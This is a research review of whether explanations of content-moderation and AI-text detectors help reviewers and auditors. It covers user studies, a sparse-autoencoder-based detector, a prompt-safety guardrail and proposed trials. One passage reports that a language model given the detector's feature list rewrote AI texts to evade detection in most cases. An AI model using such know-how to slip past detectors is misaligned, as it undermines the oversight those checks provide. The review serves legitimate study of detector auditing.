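The explanations in these experiments, written by annotators, experts or a language model, describe the text rather than what a detector computed. A tag that marks "immigrants" as the target of a post would help a moderator just as much if the detector had flagged the post for its length. Schmitt and colleagues had no working detector. In the study by Carvallo and colleagues, the classifier took the tagged text as input, but the tags do not show how it used them. The results are therefore evidence about whether explanations are helpful or persuasive, which they can be without being faithful.

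Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) came closer in an earlier experiment, *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, which used a detector made of two networks. One network selects words from a comment, and the other scores the comment from those words alone. Highlighting the selected words shows exactly which words the scoring network received, but not how they affected the score.

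Carton and colleagues asked 480 people to guess what share of a panel had called each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. Each person judged 48 comments. The researchers included many comments that the detector had misjudged, so that people would have mistakes to correct, and its predictions were right only 37.5% of the time. They tested the full highlights, a version that kept only the single most informative passage, and a keyword version that highlighted words with high weights in a separate linear classifier.

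| Shown with the comment | Correct | Too low | Too high | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Full highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and one passage | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

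The paper calls the two kinds of error false negatives and false positives. Since each row adds up to about 100%, these errors must be guesses that were too low and guesses that were too high.

Highlights did not make people more accurate. When people saw no prediction, highlights significantly increased guesses that were too low and reduced those that were too high. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. When people saw the prediction, as a reviewer of flagged posts would, highlights made no significant difference to either kind of error. Their one clear benefit was saving the time people otherwise spent weighing the prediction against their own opinion.

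The keyword version is especially relevant because it explains the detector's decisions with weights from a different model. People did about as well with these explanations as with the detector's own. The comparison is not very sensitive, since the detector rated about half the comments as non-toxic and those had few or no highlights in any version. Still, it suggests that a reviewer's performance may be very weak evidence of whether an explanation is faithful.

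None of these studies showed people neurons, autoencoder features or anything else from inside a detector. Such a trial with moderators may exist, but Dugan and colleagues, whose own detector appears below, do not include one in their review of work on autoencoder-based classifiers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which a judge reads descriptions of a model's one to five most important autoencoder features and decides whether the model is toxic. But the judge is another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. A language model does not get tired or skip the text below the edge of the screen, so the result cannot replace a trial with people.

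### A detector built for auditing

The most developed interface of this kind belongs to a detector of AI-written text described in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, October 2026). The detector runs a text through Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and converts the activations at four layers into autoencoder features. A language model has named each feature in advance, and the detector keeps only features whose names predict their activations well enough. An L1 probe on the remaining features classifies the text.

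The displayed weights therefore determine the decision, unlike those of SIREN's layer probes. Dugan and colleagues also scale every feature by its typical size before training, which makes the weights comparable. They set the penalty so that between 30 and 100 features affect the score of a typical document. A reviewer still couldn't read that many in 18 seconds, but an auditor could read them all.

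A user pastes in a text and gets a verdict, along with cards showing the most influential features for "AI" and for "human". Each card gives the feature's name, how well that name predicted its activations, its contribution to the score, and how many human and AI training texts activated it. The interface also shades the words that activated each feature, with darker shading for stronger activation. Pointing at a card hides the shading for the other features. Users can raise the required quality of the names, with some loss of accuracy.

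Dugan and colleagues report no test with users, but they did test whether the features' names and contributions describe something real in the text. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove one named feature at a time, then compared the change in the detector's score with that feature's contribution. Across versions of the detector, the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81 for academic peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for general text. In a smaller, informal check, about half the descriptions matched their features almost perfectly, while the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

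The peer reviews also show that an audit can find quirks in the data. Every detector Dugan and colleagues trained could tell human reviews from AI reviews almost perfectly, so the researchers suspected a flaw in the data. The features with the largest effects were mostly small details of wording and punctuation. One was active on opening square brackets in lists, which occurred in 7 human reviews and 22,541 reviews by a Llama model. Another was active on double colons after bold headings, which occurred in 11 human reviews and 54,293 by GPT-4o.

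Dugan and colleagues point out that such details are not necessarily bad evidence, since a habit that AI systems show everywhere is a fair sign of AI writing. Details like square brackets are more clearly bad evidence for a harm detector, because no policy forbids them.

The feature list can also help people evade the detector. When a language model rewrote AI texts to sound more human, the detector's verdict changed for at most 8.7% of them. When the model had the feature list and three attempts, the verdict changed for 60% or more with most versions of the detector, though for only about 20% with one version on peer reviews. A company might therefore give such explanations to auditors but not to the people whose posts it flags.

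### A guardrail that marks unsafe words

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a filter that comes closer to giving reviewers what they need. It checks prompts before they reach a language model, classifies each one as safe or unsafe, and marks the words that make it unsafe. The filter uses two small classifiers that share one text encoder, and its largest version has only 304 million parameters.

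The training labels for the words came from GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu asked it to list the words that made a prompt safe and, separately, the words that made it unsafe. They used its answers only if it accepted the true premise and rejected the false one, and kept only the words that appeared in both answers.

On new prompts from the datasets used in training, the largest version's marks matched GPT-4o-mini's labels with an F1 between 66 and 80, depending on the dataset. The attribution methods LIME and SHAP never exceeded 46. However, this comparison tests the plausibility of the marks, because it measures how well they match GPT-4o-mini's labels. LIME and SHAP estimate which words moved a classifier's score and were not trained to match those labels.

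Islam and Surdeanu also tested faithfulness by masking the words that the guardrail had marked most confidently. On one dataset, masking three words lowered the largest version's F1 for unsafe prompts from 87.8 to 37.8, and they conclude that the explanations are faithful. The guardrail clearly depends on these words, but the main test does not compare masking them with masking random words. Masking "bomb" in "How to make a bomb" also removes the harm, so any good detector's verdict should change, whatever words its explanation contains.

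The guardrail also doesn't use the marks to reach its verdict, so the two can disagree. A more useful test for reviewers would take harmless prompts that the guardrail wrongly flags and check whether masking the marked words removes the flag more often than masking other words does.

### How weights could help an auditor

Some direct evidence suggests that weights can teach people how a model behaves in general. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), participants edited texts to lower a classifier's confidence, first with explanations and then without. For a linear classifier based on word counts, people who had seen its weights lowered its confidence more than people who had seen no explanation. For a classifier based on BERT, popular explanations of individual decisions gave no such advantage, but the weights of a linear model trained to imitate the classifier did. The task resembles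 an auditor's more than a reviewer's, because participants had to predict how the model would respond to new text. However, the weights were attached to words, which people can understand without added labels.

A reviewer needs to know what a neuron represents before using it to assess a flag, but an auditor can start with the flags the probe got wrong. Suppose an auditor has experts recheck 400 flags from a linear sparse probe, and they find that 80 are wrong. For each flag, the auditor records which neuron contributed most, measuring all contributions from the same baseline.

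| Neuron with the largest contribution | Wrong flags | Right flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Any other | 20 | 280 | 7% |

The auditor now reads the 60 wrongly flagged messages together and sees that nearly all of them are requests for instructions, such as how to bake bread. The auditor can recognize the shortcut from these texts whether or not neuron 1 had a good name. A reviewer who handled only one of these messages would have read it and overturned the flag, and would have learned nothing more from seeing neuron 1.

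An auditor could find some shortcuts without probe weights by sorting the incorrect flags by topic or looking at individual words. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that SHAP sometimes attributed false alarms to a single trigger word, such as a swear word or a piece of political jargon. Looking at individual words works less well for shortcuts such as sentence form or tone, which don't depend on any single word. Contributions in a linear probe have another advantage, because the auditor can subtract neuron 1's contribution from every score and see exactly which flags would disappear, including correct ones.

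This method has limits. The auditor has to score the harmful posts the probe missed as well as the posts it flagged. A neuron that mostly cancels another could top the list without causing the mistakes. If the shortcut is spread over dozens of neurons, perhaps no single one will stand out. Because a near-copy may replace neuron 1 after retraining, the auditor has to repeat the check on every new probe.

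With SIREN, the auditor would have to rerun the final network for each neuron instead of subtracting. This takes more computation but is practical when nobody is waiting for the result.

### A trial with reviewers

A trial would have to use real mistakes by a real detector to show whether probe weights help reviewers. In several of the studies above, the researchers invented the errors or the explanations, so these didn't come from the workings of a detector. When a real detector wrongly flags content, something inside it caused the mistake, and a faithful explanation might reveal that cause.

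The trial could use a linear sparse probe and professional moderators. A panel of policy experts, who do not see the detector's output, would first decide which flags are wrong. The moderators would then work in four groups:

- One group sees only the post and the fact that the probe flagged it.
- Another also sees the rule in question, with the relevant words tagged by a model that knows nothing about the probe.
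- Another sees the probe's three largest contributions instead, with each neuron's name and the passage that activated it most.
- The last group sees the same display for three other selected neurons, chosen at random, with their own names and passages.

The comparison between the last two groups matters most because their displays look alike, but only one shows what produced the flag. If both groups did equally well, any benefit would come from having names and passages to look at, and faithfulness would make no difference to reviewers.

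The main outcome should be the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn, reported with the share of correct flags they overturn, because a reviewer who overturned every flag would correct all the wrong ones but also restore every threat. The trial should also record how long reviewers take and start with a practice block, since the Snapchat moderators apparently needed time to get used to unfamiliar posts.

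Suppose reviewers overturn 60% of wrong flags without an explanation. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 350 independent judgments of wrong flags per group. But judgments by the same person are not independent. If each reviewer judges 40 wrong flags and the correlation between those judgments is 0.05, the number rises by a factor of $1 + 39 \times 0.05 = 2.95$, to about 1,040. That requires 26 reviewers per group, about as many as Calabrese and colleagues recruited in total. If one flag in ten is wrong, each reviewer would have to judge 400 flagged posts, which takes about two hours at 18 seconds a post.

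Testing whether explanations help auditors would require a different trial, in which researchers plant a shortcut. They could train a probe on data in which nearly all the harmful texts are requests for instructions. One group of auditors would see only the texts and the probe's verdicts, and another would also see the contributions. The researchers would measure how long each auditor takes to identify the shortcut, and whether the auditor's proposed correction reduces wrong flags on new data without letting more threats through.
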